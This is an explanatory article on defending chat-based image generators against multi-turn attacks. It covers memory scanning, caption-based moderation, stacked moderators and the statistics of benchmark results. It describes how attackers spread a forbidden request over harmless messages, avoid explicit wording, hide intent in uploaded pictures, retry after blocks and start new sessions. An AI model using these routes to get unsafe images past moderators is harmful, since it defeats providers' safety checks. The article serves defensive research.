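# Defending Image Generators Against Multi-Turn Attacks: Memory Scanning, Caption-Based Moderation and Stacked Moderators

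## How a conversational image generator remembers and filters requests

An image generator is a service that makes or edits pictures from written instructions. The term covers the image model, the chat window and the filters. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each offer one. People mostly ask for a picture, look at the result and then ask for changes, so the service has to work out from earlier messages what "it" or "the boat" refers to. To do this, it keeps a record of the conversation, called the session memory, and combines it with the latest message before making the next image.

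The same record creates a security problem. Providers forbid certain images, including sexual and violent ones, and run filters to block them. In a multi-turn attack, an attacker spreads a request for a forbidden image over several messages that each look harmless. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, built such an attack, which relies on the service's own memory to reassemble the request. They then tested three defences: scanning the stored conversation, moderating a caption of the finished image, and adding further moderators to the chain. All three add to an ordinary pipeline, which is easiest to follow with a harmless request.

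### One picture in four messages

Suppose a user asks an image generator to "Generate an image of a lighthouse on a rocky coast" and then to "Make it night time with a full moon". (Both prompts come from *Image Generation Tool*, xAI's developer documentation for Grok's image feature.) Next, the user asks for a red rowing boat in the water, and finally asks for the boat to be blue.

The steps below follow VisionFlow, a simulated service that Zhao and colleagues built for their tests and modelled on commercial chat products. The first message, a single sentence, goes to the input moderator, a filter that checks the user's latest message before generation starts. If the moderator judges it "unsafe", the turn ends with a failure notice; otherwise the message goes on to the session memory. The memory is still empty, so the image model receives only the lighthouse request. The output moderator,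 a second filter, then checks the finished picture and either releases it to the user or blocks it. VisionFlow stores the message in memory only if the picture is released, and otherwise discards it.

On the later turns the filters and the image model begin to work from different material. With a memory that keeps a running summary, the session looks like this:

| Turn | Input moderator receives | Image model receives | Output moderator receives |
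|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Generate an image of a lighthouse on a rocky coast" | A lighthouse on a rocky coast | The lighthouse |
| 2 | "Make it night time with a full moon" | A lighthouse on a rocky coast at night under a full moon | The lighthouse by moonlight |
| 3 | "Put a red rowing boat in the water" | The moonlit scene with a red rowing boat in the water | The moonlit scene with a red boat |
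| 4 | "Paint the boat blue" | The moonlit scene with a blue rowing boat in the water | The moonlit scene with a blue boat |

By the fourth turn, the input moderator receives only four words about a boat, while the image model receives a description of the entire scene.

Developers can inspect the combined text in some services. Grok's chat model writes the image model's prompt, and xAI returns that prompt with the picture. OpenAI has a similar field for the revised prompt. In its example, the original prompt describes a cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the revised version adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The text that reaches an image model may contain things that no user typed. When a filter blocks a request, the error message can show whether the block came at the input or the output stage, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide.

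### The pipeline as a formula

Zhao and colleagues write the whole process in one line:

**I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))**

It reads from the inside outwards.

- **Q** is the sequence of the user's messages, {q₁, q₂, …, qᵣ}, where r is the number of the current round. In the lighthouse session r reaches 4, and q₄ is "Paint the boat blue".
- **F_in** is the input moderator, or several of them.
- **Mem** is the memory mechanism. It takes the messages that passed and returns one combined request.
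- **M** is the image model, which turns the combined request into a picture.
- **F_out** is the output moderator.
- **I** is the image that the user finally gets. If either filter blocks, there is no I, only a failure notice.

The notation hides one thing. F_in(Q) looks as if the filter weighed the whole sequence at once, but the input moderator in this pipeline checks q₁ when q₁ arrives, then q₂ when q₂ arrives, and so on. A version that shows this would have two steps:

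mᵣ = Mem(mᵣ₋₁, F_in(qᵣ))

Iᵣ = F_out(M(mᵣ))

Here mᵣ₋₁ is the record from the earlier turns, and mᵣ is that record updated with the new message. Mem is the first step in the pipeline that combines messages from different turns.

### Three kinds of session memory

The image model's input depends a good deal on how Mem works. Zhao and colleagues describe three Mem designs used in industry.

The simplest memory keeps the full history. The system stores every exchange in a list, labelled by who wrote it, and joins the whole list into a single prompt for each new request. This loses nothing, but the prompt grows with the conversation and the relevant parts get harder to pick out. In the lighthouse session, the final prompt would mention a red boat and then a blue one, and the image model would have to resolve the conflict.

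A running summary avoids the clutter of a full conversation history. After each exchange, a language model condenses the conversation into a short description for the image model. If the user asks for a red boat and then a blue one, the summary drops the red boat. It may also lose small details that the user still wanted. According to Zhao and colleagues, DALL·E 3, the image model that OpenAI attached to ChatGPT, uses this kind of summary.

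The remaining design relies on retrieval. The system converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for every new message it fetches the stored entries with the closest vectors. This filters out repetition and keeps the prompt focused, but it can also leave out something that matters to the picture but has little to do with the latest message. For example, "Paint the boat blue" is closer in meaning to the earlier message about the boat than to the one about the moon. The retrieval memory in VisionFlow considered only five messages, so a session of four would lose nothing, but after twenty messages the one about the moon might well be left out.

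Zhao and colleagues tested how much of a prompt each memory design preserves. With the filters off, they spread known prompts over several turns and compared the memory's version with the original. They used two published sets of unsafe prompts, UnsafeDiff with 30 and VBCDE with 100. On their similarity scale, 1.0 is the original prompt itself and about 0.8 can indicate the same meaning. On UnsafeDiff, the full history scored 0.880, retrieval 0.801 and the summary 0.755. On VBCDE, the summary rose to 0.817 and retrieval fell to 0.650, a drop they attribute to the five-message limit. The ranking of summary and retrieval therefore changes with the prompt set, though UnsafeDiff is very small.

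They also used the CLIP score, a standard measure of how well an image matches a text, to compare the resulting pictures with the original request. For UnsafeDiff, the original prompt sent in one piece scored 0.314, compared with 0.298 for the full history, 0.283 for the summary and 0.282 for retrieval. A provider would want to keep these drops as small as possible, because they make users repeat requests. But a memory that accurately rebuilds harmless requests will also tend to rebuild forbidden ones.

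### When the picture is part of the memory

The three designs above store text, which suited services where a chat model wrote a prompt and a separate model drew a new picture from it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) described image generation built into the chat model, which could also take pictures as input and transform them. Models that both read and draw images have since become common, and in an editing session they carry the previous picture into the next turn.

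Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for such models, set out a four-turn session as a chain. Writing T for an instruction and I for an image:

T₁ → I₁,  I₁ + T₂ → I₂,  I₂ + T₃ → I₃,  I₃ + T₄ → I₄

On the last turn of the lighthouse session, the model would receive the moonlit picture with the red boat and the words "Paint the boat blue". The text no longer mentions a lighthouse, but the lighthouse stays in the scene because it is in the picture.

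How far back the visual memory reaches differs between systems. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs*, put the difference into two formulas. They write the history up to turn t as a list of pairs, Hₜ = {(T₁, I₁), …, (Tₜ, Iₜ)}. A system with the full history draws the next image from the distribution

p(Iₜ₊₁ | Tₜ₊₁, Hₜ)

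that is, from the new instruction together with every earlier instruction and image. A system with a short memory uses

p(Iₜ₊₁ | Tₜ₊₁, Iₜ)

and has only the new instruction and the latest image to go on. The short version is good enough for a plain series of edits, because the latest picture already contains nearly everything. It breaks down when the user wants to undo the last two changes, or asks for a portrait of somebody who was given a name in the first round and does not appear in the latest image.

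Some image editors use earlier images and instructions, while others use only the previous output and the current instruction. *MTEdit* (2026), a study of multi-turn editing, places FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 in the second group. Even a model with access to the history may not use it. In an example from *Edit-R2* (2026), all the competing models ignored a colour rule by the third turn, though it was meant to hold for the whole session. The developers of a rival method picked this example, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

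Carrying pictures forward can also degrade them. Each time a system encodes and decodes an image, it introduces small errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that these add up over the turns until faces begin to change. To address this, they store the model's internal image tokens and reuse them directly. Such consistency is now a selling point, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* lists steadier characters and products over several rounds of editing among the main changes in OpenAI's newer release.

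Zhao and colleagues described the interfaces for outside developers as stateless, meaning that each request is processed without memory of earlier ones. But OpenAI and xAI now document multi-turn editing for developers, with earlier images still available on later turns. An app built on these interfaces can therefore have the same weakness as the chat product.

### Why a filter can miss a request spread over several messages

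A filter that checks each message separately can miss what the messages mean together. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), a collection of image edits for training, includes a session in which one instruction adds a hat to a cat and the next is to "change the color of it". A filter that receives only the second instruction cannot determine that "it" is a hat. This is harmless here, but a "safe" verdict on such a message means only that its words are acceptable by themselves. Four such verdicts in a row do not show that the picture the four messages describe together is safe. Lee and colleagues likewise note that checks on a single step or a single medium often miss a violation that arises only from the combination.

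Zhao and colleagues suggest that filters work this way for largely technical reasons: a memory may combine messages as vectors, which leaves no combined text for a text filter to read. This explains retrieval designs better than designs that keep a full history or a running summary. In those, the combined request exists as plain text just before it reaches the image model, so a provider could check it there.

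The output moderator is in a better position because it checks the finished picture, however many messages produced it. Its difficulty is recognising forbidden content from the image alone. When the generator's memory includes the previous picture, a text filter on the input side may scan the entire conversation and still miss what that picture contributes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check on the instruction and input image together, which addresses this gap for the current edit.

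One measure of how well a set of filters works is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that end in a delivered image judged unsafe. The judge is usually another AI model. Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, while Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three models and checked their risk ratings against human raters, finding a correlation of 0.962. Rates from separate studies can't be compared directly because the requests and judges differ. A low rate can also overstate how well the filters work, because an attack fails when the model draws the wrong thing, even if no filter stopped it.

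The other measure is how often the service blocks harmless requests or images, such as the lighthouse. These blocks are called false refusals. A service that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to ordinary users, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Where the three defences go

In the order in which a request travels, with the additions in bold:

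message → input moderator → session memory → **memory scanner** → image model → output moderator → **captioner and text moderator** → user

A memory scanner checks the combined session memory just before it reaches the image model. In the formula it sits between Mem and M:

I = F_out(M(**F_mem**(Mem(F_in(Q)))))

On the fourth turn of the lighthouse example, it would read the description of the whole scene, whereas the input moderator received only the words about the boat.

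Caption-based moderation takes place after M. A model writes a caption describing the finished image, and a text moderator judges the caption. The user receives the image, not the caption. This check can replace the existing output moderator or, as in the line above, come after it.

Stacked moderators are filters in a chain, any one of which can block the request or the image. A provider can put a second filter on the messages, the memory or the picture. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that added the caption check after an existing image moderator.

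## How well ordinary filters hold up over several turns

Memory scanning, caption-based moderation and extra moderators are worth adding only if they stop images that the ordinary pipeline lets through. Lee and colleagues measured how much gets through by testing finished models from the outside. Zhao and colleagues built their own service, which let them change one filter at a time.

### The same forbidden picture in one prompt and in four turns

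UniSAFE, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, contains 6,802 test cases across seven types of task, four of which produce an image. For those four, the researchers turned each of 781 descriptions of forbidden images into a single prompt, an edit to one picture, a combination of several pictures, and a four-turn editing session. Because the target image stays the same, a difference in results between the single prompt and the four-turn session should mostly come from how the request was made.

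Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) scored every response, and a refusal counted as safe. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores within each type of harm before averaging across types, so that a type with many test cases didn't dominate. The shares of unsafe output were:

| Model | Single prompt | One edit | Four-turn editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
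| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |

Attacks on both commercial models succeeded more often over four turns than with a single prompt, by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5. But much of the increase appears after one edit, including 7.6 of Gemini's 9.9 points. In the editing cases, the starting picture and the instruction are each harmless alone but harmful together. Moving part of the request from the text into a picture therefore seems to matter at least as much as adding turns. GPT-5's highest attack success rate on any image task, 34.8%, came from combining several harmless pictures.

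By contrast, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn ones on Qwen-Image, an open model, and on the other seven open models that could do both tasks. Lee and colleagues note that open models generate an image whether or not the request is safe. With no filter to get past, an attacker gains nothing by spreading a request over several messages, and each extra turn is another chance for the model to draw the wrong thing.

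The severity ratings fit this explanation. On the judges' scale, a refusal scores 0, a harmless image 1, and a harmful image 2 or 3. The share of unsafe output from OmniGen2, another open model, fell from 55.8% with a single prompt to 17.4% over four turns. Its average four-turn rating was 1.29, as expected if the model nearly always drew something but usually missed the forbidden target. GPT-5 averaged 0.97 over four turns, and an average below 1 is possible only if some requests ended in refusal.

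On image tasks, every refusal by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 was an error or an empty response from the surrounding system. By contrast, GPT-5 mostly refused text tasks in words. Lee and colleagues suspect that the image refusals came from separate filters around image generation. If so, the commercial figures in the table largely measure how well those filters work.

### Image models released in 2026

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested five image models over several turns, including GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Image, which are newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. They studied a different kind of harm, in which the panels of a two- to five-panel picture story each look ordinary but together convey a hateful message about a group of people.

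The team wrote 55 such stories and produced each in two languages and three visual styles, making 330 versions. They ran every version three times on each of the five models, for 4,950 sessions in total, and repeated a blocked request once, as an ordinary user might. The models produced a full series of pictures in 4,717 sessions, or 95%. Human annotators judged that more than 80% of the completed series from each model conveyed the hateful story, including 99.0% of those from GPT Image 2. The newer models conveyed the story more often than their predecessors.

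These percentages differ from UniSAFE's attack success rates because they leave out failed sessions and because no single picture in a series is forbidden. They suggest that better consistency between turns, which makes these models more useful, also makes them easier to misuse. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of the risks of realistic AI images, concludes that security evaluations should follow whole editing sessions instead of testing single prompts.

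### A service with interchangeable filters

Testers of a commercial product can see that an unsafe image got through, but not which filter missed it. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by building a simulated service, VisionFlow, and choosing every part themselves. In the default set-up, the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws the pictures, the memory keeps the full history, and two moderators from OpenAI check the messages and the images. The random seed, which controls the randomness in drawing, stays fixed within a session so that the pictures change mainly because the instructions do.

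The main tests use two sets of forbidden requests. VBCDE covers violence, gore, illegal activities, discrimination and pornography. UnsafeDiff covers harassment, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. All versions of the paper list 100 prompts for VBCDE, but the number for UnsafeDiff is 50 in the first version, *Inception*, and 30 in a later one.

The published percentages fit 50 UnsafeDiff prompts better than 30. The default set-up had an attack success rate of 28.7% on UnsafeDiff, which matches 43 successes in 150 trials, or 50 prompts run three times each. Thirty prompts run three times would give 90 trials, and no whole number of successes in 90 gives 28.7%. The VBCDE rate of 32.3% likewise matches 97 successes in 300 trials, or 100 prompts run three times each. The figure of 50 is an inference, since the paper does not state the number of runs, and a few other UnsafeDiff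 results fit 300 trials but not 150.

ChatGPT-4o classified each delivered image as safe or unsafe. To check its accuracy, three of the researchers labelled a separate set of generated images by hand, and ChatGPT-4o labelled the same images. It flagged 93.7% of the unsafe images and none of the safe ones. If it missed the same share of unsafe images in the main test, the true rate is about 30.6% rather than the measured 28.7%.

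However, the check was easier than the real task. The researchers kept only images on which all three of them agreed, which removed the borderline cases where a judge is most likely to be wrong. They also told ChatGPT-4o which kind of harm to look for and how to define it, information that an output moderator in a live service doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues consider a judge that misses 6.3% of unsafe images unsuitable as a safety filter.

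In the default set-up, the attack succeeded 32.3% of the time on VBCDE and 28.7% on UnsafeDiff, and needed an average of 12.2 and 10.3 messages respectively. These rates are the baseline for the three defences. Replacing Stable Diffusion 3.5 with either of two other open image models changed them by no more than two points, so the baseline depends little on which of the three models is used. Translating the messages raised the UnsafeDiff rate to 31.3% in French and 32.3% in German.

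Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 prompts from I2P, a larger collection of unsafe requests, and it succeeded on 26.8%. An earlier method that puts the whole request into one prompt succeeded on 9.2%. This supports the idea that the filters are worse at blocking a request spread over several turns. But a multi-turn attack that the researchers adapted from text chatbots succeeded on only 2.4%, so extra turns alone aren't enough to get past the filters.

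### One filter at a time

The researchers assembled nine filters, which work in quite different ways:

| Filter | What it checks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Message | Looks for banned words |
| Text embedding detector | Message | Compares the meaning of the text with unsafe concepts |
| OpenAI text moderator | Message | Classifies the text with OpenAI's moderation model |
| Image classifier | Picture | Uses a vision model trained to spot explicit images |
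| Q16 | Picture | Looks for harmful content in a numerical summary of the image |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Picture | Compares the image with 17 sensitive concepts |
| OpenAI image moderator | Picture | Classifies the image with OpenAI's moderation model |
| Llama Guard | Picture | Uses a vision-language model |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | Uses a vision-language model |

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text.

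The attack succeeded 45.3% of the time on average when VisionFlow used only a text filter, and 34.6% when it used only an image filter. LlavaGuard was the best single filter, with an attack success rate of 22.7%. Zhao and colleagues do not name the prompt set for these figures, but it was probably UnsafeDiff, because their result for OpenAI's two moderators together, 28.7%, matches the UnsafeDiff result. LlavaGuard alone therefore did at least as well as this default pair.

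The averages hide differences between the filters. The text average counts a crude keyword list the same as a modern moderator, so the gap of 10.7 points between text and image filters depends partly on which filters the researchers happened to include.

LlavaGuard may have done well because it is built on a vision-language model. According to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of image models, ordinary classifiers depend on large, fixed training sets and generalise poorly to kinds of unsafe content missing from those sets. Filters built on vision-language models can assess new kinds of content without further training. But they need a carefully written safety policy, so two providers with different policies could get different results from the same filter.

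### Why the finished picture reveals more than any one message

If a provider banned pictures of blue boats by moonlight, no single message in the lighthouse session would break that rule, but the fourth picture would.

An attacker can also change the wording of a request far more freely than the content of the picture. Whatever makes an image unsafe has to be visible when the output moderator checks it, even if the messages looked harmless. If the attacker softens the picture enough to get past the filter, it may no longer be forbidden.

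Checking images helps only if the filter recognises what it is shown, and image filters often fail at that even without a multi-turn attack. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) used single prompts to generate harmful images with five open models, then compared the verdicts of automatic moderation tools with human ratings of 1,500 of the images. The tools had high precision (most of the images they flagged were harmful) but low recall (they missed many harmful images), and they did especially badly with stereotypes and hate speech. An image filter can therefore outperform a message filter and still let through about a third of the attempts, as the average of 34.6% suggests.

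The advantage disappears when the harm comes from several pictures read together. A single picture may show everything the messages built up, but not the meaning it takes on when it follows another picture. Leng and colleagues ran existing safety detectors on 969 hateful picture stories. LlavaGuard, the best single filter in VisionFlow, caught none of them. Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%, Q16 caught 34.9%, and a strong general-purpose vision-language model caught 67.5%.

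### How much of a difference could be chance

An attack success rate comes from a limited number of trials, so it would change somewhat with other prompts. A 95% interval gives a range for the true difference between two rates. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured in n₁ and n₂ independent trials, the calculation is:

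Difference: d = p₁ − p₂

Standard error: SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

95% interval: d ± 1.96 × SE

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one experiment to the next. If the interval includes zero, chance alone could plausibly explain the result.

UniSAFE reports rates for GPT-5 of 31.3% over four turns and 26.4% with a single prompt, with 781 cases each. That increase of 4.9 points has a standard error of 2.3 points and a confidence interval from 0.4 to 9.4 points. Gemini 2.5's increase of 9.9 points has an interval from 5.0 to 14.8. These estimates are approximate because the formula treats the rates as simple proportions, while Lee and colleagues averaged theirs by type of harm. Still, the increase is clear for Gemini 2.5 and only just distinguishable from zero for GPT-5.

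The VisionFlow tests are smaller. LlavaGuard's 22.7% is 6.0 points below the 28.7% of the default pair. Assuming 150 trials for each:

SE = √[(0.287 × 0.713)/150 + (0.227 × 0.773)/150] ≈ 0.050

The interval is 6.0 ± 9.9 points, or −3.9 to 15.9, so LlavaGuard may be much better than the default pair or slightly worse. This conclusion holds despite the doubt about the number of trials, because the interval also includes zero with 90 or 300 trials.

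#### Repeated runs of the same prompt

The formula assumes independent trials, but three runs of one prompt are not independent. Some requests are easier to get past a filter than others, and a prompt that succeeds once is likely to succeed again. Three runs of 50 prompts therefore provide less information than one run of 150 different prompts.

In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues resent the message sequences that had succeeded. Across twelve combinations of filters, the attack had first succeeded on 45% to 54% of the VBCDE prompts, and 70% to 88% of the successful sequences worked a second time. If the trials had been independent, the success rate on resending would have been about the same as the original rate.

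A correlation ρ expresses this on a scale where 0 means that the runs are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree. If p is the share that succeeds at first and q the share of those that succeeds again, then

ρ = (q − p)/(1 − p)

For the twelve combinations, ρ lies between 0.40 and 0.78. These values are probably somewhat high for the main test, because resending a sequence that has already worked is easier than starting the attack from scratch.

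With k runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For three runs and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 2.2, so the standard error is about 1.5 times as large. This widens the interval for LlavaGuard and the default pair from 6.0 ± 9.9 to 6.0 ± 14.6 points.

#### The same prompts for both filters

Using the same prompts for both filters pulls the other way. If a prompt is hard for one filter, it tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. In a formula:

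Var(p₁ − p₂) = Var(p₁) + Var(p₂) − 2 Cov(p₁, p₂)

Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two rates tend to rise and fall together. If the two rates had equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would shrink to about 0.71 times its value without correlation. The interval would then be 6.0 ± 10.3 points, close to the original interval.

A researcher who has the result for every prompt doesn't have to guess either correlation. They can subtract the success rate under one filter from the rate under the other for each prompt, then average the differences. The standard error of that average is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of prompts. This method counts each prompt once, however many times the researchers ran it, and accounts for the pairing. The published tables give only overall rates, so intervals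 for the VisionFlow results have to use the simpler formula. At rates near 30%, that formula gives margins of about ±7 percentage points for VBCDE and ±10 for UnsafeDiff.

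## Scanning the stored conversation

The memory scanner that Zhao and colleagues tested reads the combined session text, so it can reject a request before the service draws anything.

### The scanner as an algorithm

On turn r, the service holds a record of the earlier turns, mᵣ₋₁, and receives a new message, qᵣ. Once qᵣ has passed the input moderator, the service works through these steps:

1. Combine the record and the new message: m = Mem(mᵣ₋₁, qᵣ).
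2. Send m to a text moderator.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", reject the request and keep the old record, mᵣ₋₁.
4. Otherwise, pass m to the image model.

Keeping the old record in step 3 follows from VisionFlow's rule that it saves a message only after releasing a picture.

Zhao and colleagues scanned the stored conversation with OpenAI's moderation model, which they also used for the default input and output checks. Since the scan applies the same moderator to a different text, the test mostly measures the value of checking the stored conversation.

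The text depends on the memory design:

| Session memory | What the scanner reads | On the fourth lighthouse turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message in the session | All four messages, with the boat first red and then blue |
| Running summary | The condensed description | A moonlit lighthouse scene with a blue boat |
| Retrieval | The stored entries most relevant to the new message | "Paint the boat blue" and the entries closest to it in meaning |

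If a provider banned blue boats by moonlight, the fourth message would still pass the input moderator, but a scanner given either the full history or the summary could catch the violation. With retrieval, the scanner could catch it only if the memory fetched the message about the moon. If the memory left that message out, the image model wouldn't receive it either and would probably draw a daytime scene, which the rule allows.

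That match holds only if nothing changes the text after the scan. If a chat model rewrites the prompt, the scanner has to read the rewritten version, or it will miss anything the model added.

### What the scanner changed in the test

The attack success rate fell on both prompt sets, and the attack needed more messages:

| Prompt set | Default filters | With scanner | Fall | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
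| VBCDE | 32.3% | 27.7% | 4.6 points | 12.18 → 14.06 |
| UnsafeDiff | 28.7% | 21.3% | 7.4 points | 10.26 → 11.78 |

The scanner reduced successful attacks by about a seventh on VBCDE and a quarter on UnsafeDiff. Zhao and colleagues call it the most effective of their defences. This is true for UnsafeDiff, but on VBCDE, adding a caption check to the existing image moderator worked slightly better.

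The method for comparing two rates gives these intervals, assuming 300 independent trials for VBCDE and 150 for UnsafeDiff:

VBCDE: SE = √[(0.323 × 0.677)/300 + (0.277 × 0.723)/300] ≈ 0.037, so the fall is 4.6 ± 7.3 points, or −2.7 to 11.9.

UnsafeDiff: SE = √[(0.287 × 0.713)/150 + (0.213 × 0.787)/150] ≈ 0.050, so the fall is 7.4 ± 9.8 points, or −2.4 to 17.2.

Both intervals include zero, so either result could be chance. The UnsafeDiff conclusion depends on the number of trials, which is uncertain. With 300 independent trials, the interval would run from 0.5 to 14.3 points and just exclude zero. But 300 trials would mean running 50 prompts six times each, or 30 prompts ten times each. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same prompt, and making the same allowance as before for using identical prompts under both set-ups, the margin grows to between 10 and 12 points and the interval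 includes zero again.

Both prompt sets show a fall, which is some evidence that the benefit is real. The average of the two falls, weighted toward the more precise one, is 5.6 ± 5.9 points. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the data don't rule out zero.

The number of messages rose by about 15% on each set. Zhao and colleagues publish only averages, without the spread needed to calculate a confidence interval. If those averages include failed attacks, dividing them by the success rate gives the number of messages an attacker sends per unsafe image. That number rises from about 38 to 51 on VBCDE and from about 36 to 55 on UnsafeDiff. A provider that limits how many pictures a user can request would therefore benefit more from the scanner than one would expect from the success rates alone.

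#### Only one memory design

By default, the figures in this comparison are for full-history memory. Zhao and colleagues explain how to adapt the scanner to summary-based or retrieval-based memory, but report no results for either.

The omission matters because some memory designs are more vulnerable than others. When the researchers sent previously successful message sequences from UnsafeDiff again without a scanner, 25.7% worked with a running summary, 21.3% with the full history and 18.0% with retrieval. But first-time attacks succeeded more often with the full history (about 40%) than with the summary (about 30%).

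A scanner might well do better on a summary. The language model that condenses the session may explicitly name something the user only described, and a moderator can catch the name. The model may also tone the scene down, which would leave the scanner less to flag but probably make the picture milder too. The full-history result doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Why the gain may have been small

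Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combined text can describe how something looks without naming it. A session about a tall coastal tower with a lamp at the top may never contain the word "lighthouse", so a text classifier finds nothing to flag even when the messages are joined. They call this a plausible explanation and did not test it.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of things that are harmless separately but form an unsafe scene together. Its test set has about 20,000 prompts built from 51 such pairs. Each request arrives in a single message, so no memory is involved, yet safety filters missed many of the unsafe combinations. A detector the team trained for this problem did worse on pairs it had not seen in training. A classifier can therefore miss an unsafe request even when it has the full description, if it judges the parts separately.

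This explanation is incomplete, because the image model works from the same combined text and still draws the forbidden thing. Unless the model adds it by chance, the text must contain enough information for a good enough reader to predict what the picture will show. The classifier's failure to flag anything may therefore reflect its own limitations more than the content of the text.

#### A weak moderator

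OpenAI's text moderator, which did the scanning, was not strong against this attack. As VisionFlow's only filter, it left an attack success rate of 47.3%, compared with 48.7% for a simple list of banned words and 40.0% for a detector that compares meanings. OpenAI's moderator did hardly better than the word list, as one would expect if it depends heavily on explicit wording.

These rates come from separate messages, though, so they don't show how the moderator handles a whole session. Leng and colleagues' test of hateful picture stories offers an indirect comparison. When the panels were joined into one image, OpenAI's moderation model caught 7.3% of the stories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose vision-language model, caught 66.7%. Both models received the whole story, so the difference lay in how well they could interpret the panels together.

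#### A memory that loses information

Lossy memory explains little here, because the full history preserves requests best. Losing part of a forbidden request would also tend to spoil the picture, so the attack would fail anyway. The full history may be hard to judge because it is a list of short instructions, some of which replace earlier ones, rather than the single description that people usually give a moderator.

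#### An attacker who tries again

The scanner rejects a request but leaves the session open, and the attack in the test responds to a rejection by trying again. A scanner could therefore catch many forbidden requests on the first attempt and still only slightly lower the final success rate. Attacks took about 1.9 more messages each on VBCDE and 1.5 more on UnsafeDiff, which is consistent with this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often when it was allowed more messages. They do not report how often the scanner rejected a request, which would show how far retries explain the small drop in success.

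A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of wording from that of moderator strength. Researchers would give OpenAI's moderator and a stronger language model each forbidden prompt in both its original form and the form rebuilt from memory. If OpenAI's moderator flagged the originals but missed the rebuilt versions, the change in wording would explain the misses. If the stronger model flagged both, a better scanner would solve much of the problem. Until someone runs the experiment, a combination seems most likely, in which the session avoids the obvious words and the moderator fails to detect the meaning without them.

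### What a text scanner cannot see

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a moonlit lighthouse with a red boat and types "Paint the boat blue". The session memory contains only those four words, so the scanner has no more information than the input moderator had, although the image model receives the whole photograph.

The missing part of the request is in the picture, so a better text classifier would not fix this. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) tested a guardrail on unsafe image edits. The guardrail rejected 4.1% of requests when it worked from text extracted from the images and 65.0% when a vision-language model interpreted the images first. Both versions used the same text classifier, so the improvement came from the classifier's input.

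Pictures the service made itself are less of a problem if it keeps the messages that produced them. A provider can store earlier messages just for the scanner, even if the editing model has a short memory. But the messages describe only what the user asked for, and the image model may have added things the user didn't request.

VisionFlow discards blocked messages, so a scanner that reads only VisionFlow's memory also has no record of refused requests. A user with ten recent refusals looks the same as one with none. Deleting blocked messages keeps forbidden content out of later pictures, but it removes a useful warning sign.

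Every new chat starts with an empty session memory. If a user saves a picture from one session and uploads it in another, the second scanner receives none of the earlier text. Linking a person's sessions would help, though it would reduce their privacy somewhat. It would not help if they continued from another account or on another company's service.

### Monitors for whole image sessions

Leng and colleagues tested a scanner with a much stronger judge. Before the service generates each picture, their monitor joins the latest prompt to all the earlier ones and uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check whether the sequence conveys a hateful message. If the check finds one, the service blocks the request and ends the session.

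The test used 110 hateful stories, made up of 55 plots in English and Chinese, and 110 harmless stories with nearly the same wording. The monitor caught 107 of the hateful stories, or 97.3%, and flagged two of the harmless ones. Because the two groups were so similar, the monitor could not succeed by reacting to a particular character or setting.

In a second version, the user supplies the first picture and builds on it with prompts. The judge receives that picture along with the text at every turn. It caught 92.6% of 969 hateful sessions and flagged none of 990 harmless ones. This version covers the uploaded photograph in the lighthouse example, but the judge still does not receive the pictures the model generates later.

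The judge has to be separate from the image generator. When the team asked Gemini 3.1 Image to assess 100 stories itself, it often drew or edited a picture instead of answering. It was right 68% of the time, with those responses counted as errors.

These results look far better than the scanner's in VisionFlow, but the tests differ in ways that favour the monitor:

| | Scanner in VisionFlow | Monitor for picture stories |
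|---|---|---|
| Judge | OpenAI's moderation model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Forbidden content | One unsafe picture | A hateful message across two to five pictures |
| After a block | The session continues | The session ends |
| The user's messages | Change in response to blocks | Follow a fixed script |
| What the figure measures | Attacks that succeed despite the scanner | Hateful stories that the monitor flags |

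The fixed script probably makes the largest difference. Nobody in the second test rewrote a story to get past the monitor, so the 97.3% catch rate applies only to attempts that weren't designed to evade it. The stories' subject may also make them easier for a text judge to catch, because some depend on captions or speech bubbles whose words appear in the prompt, while violent or sexual pictures don't need such text.

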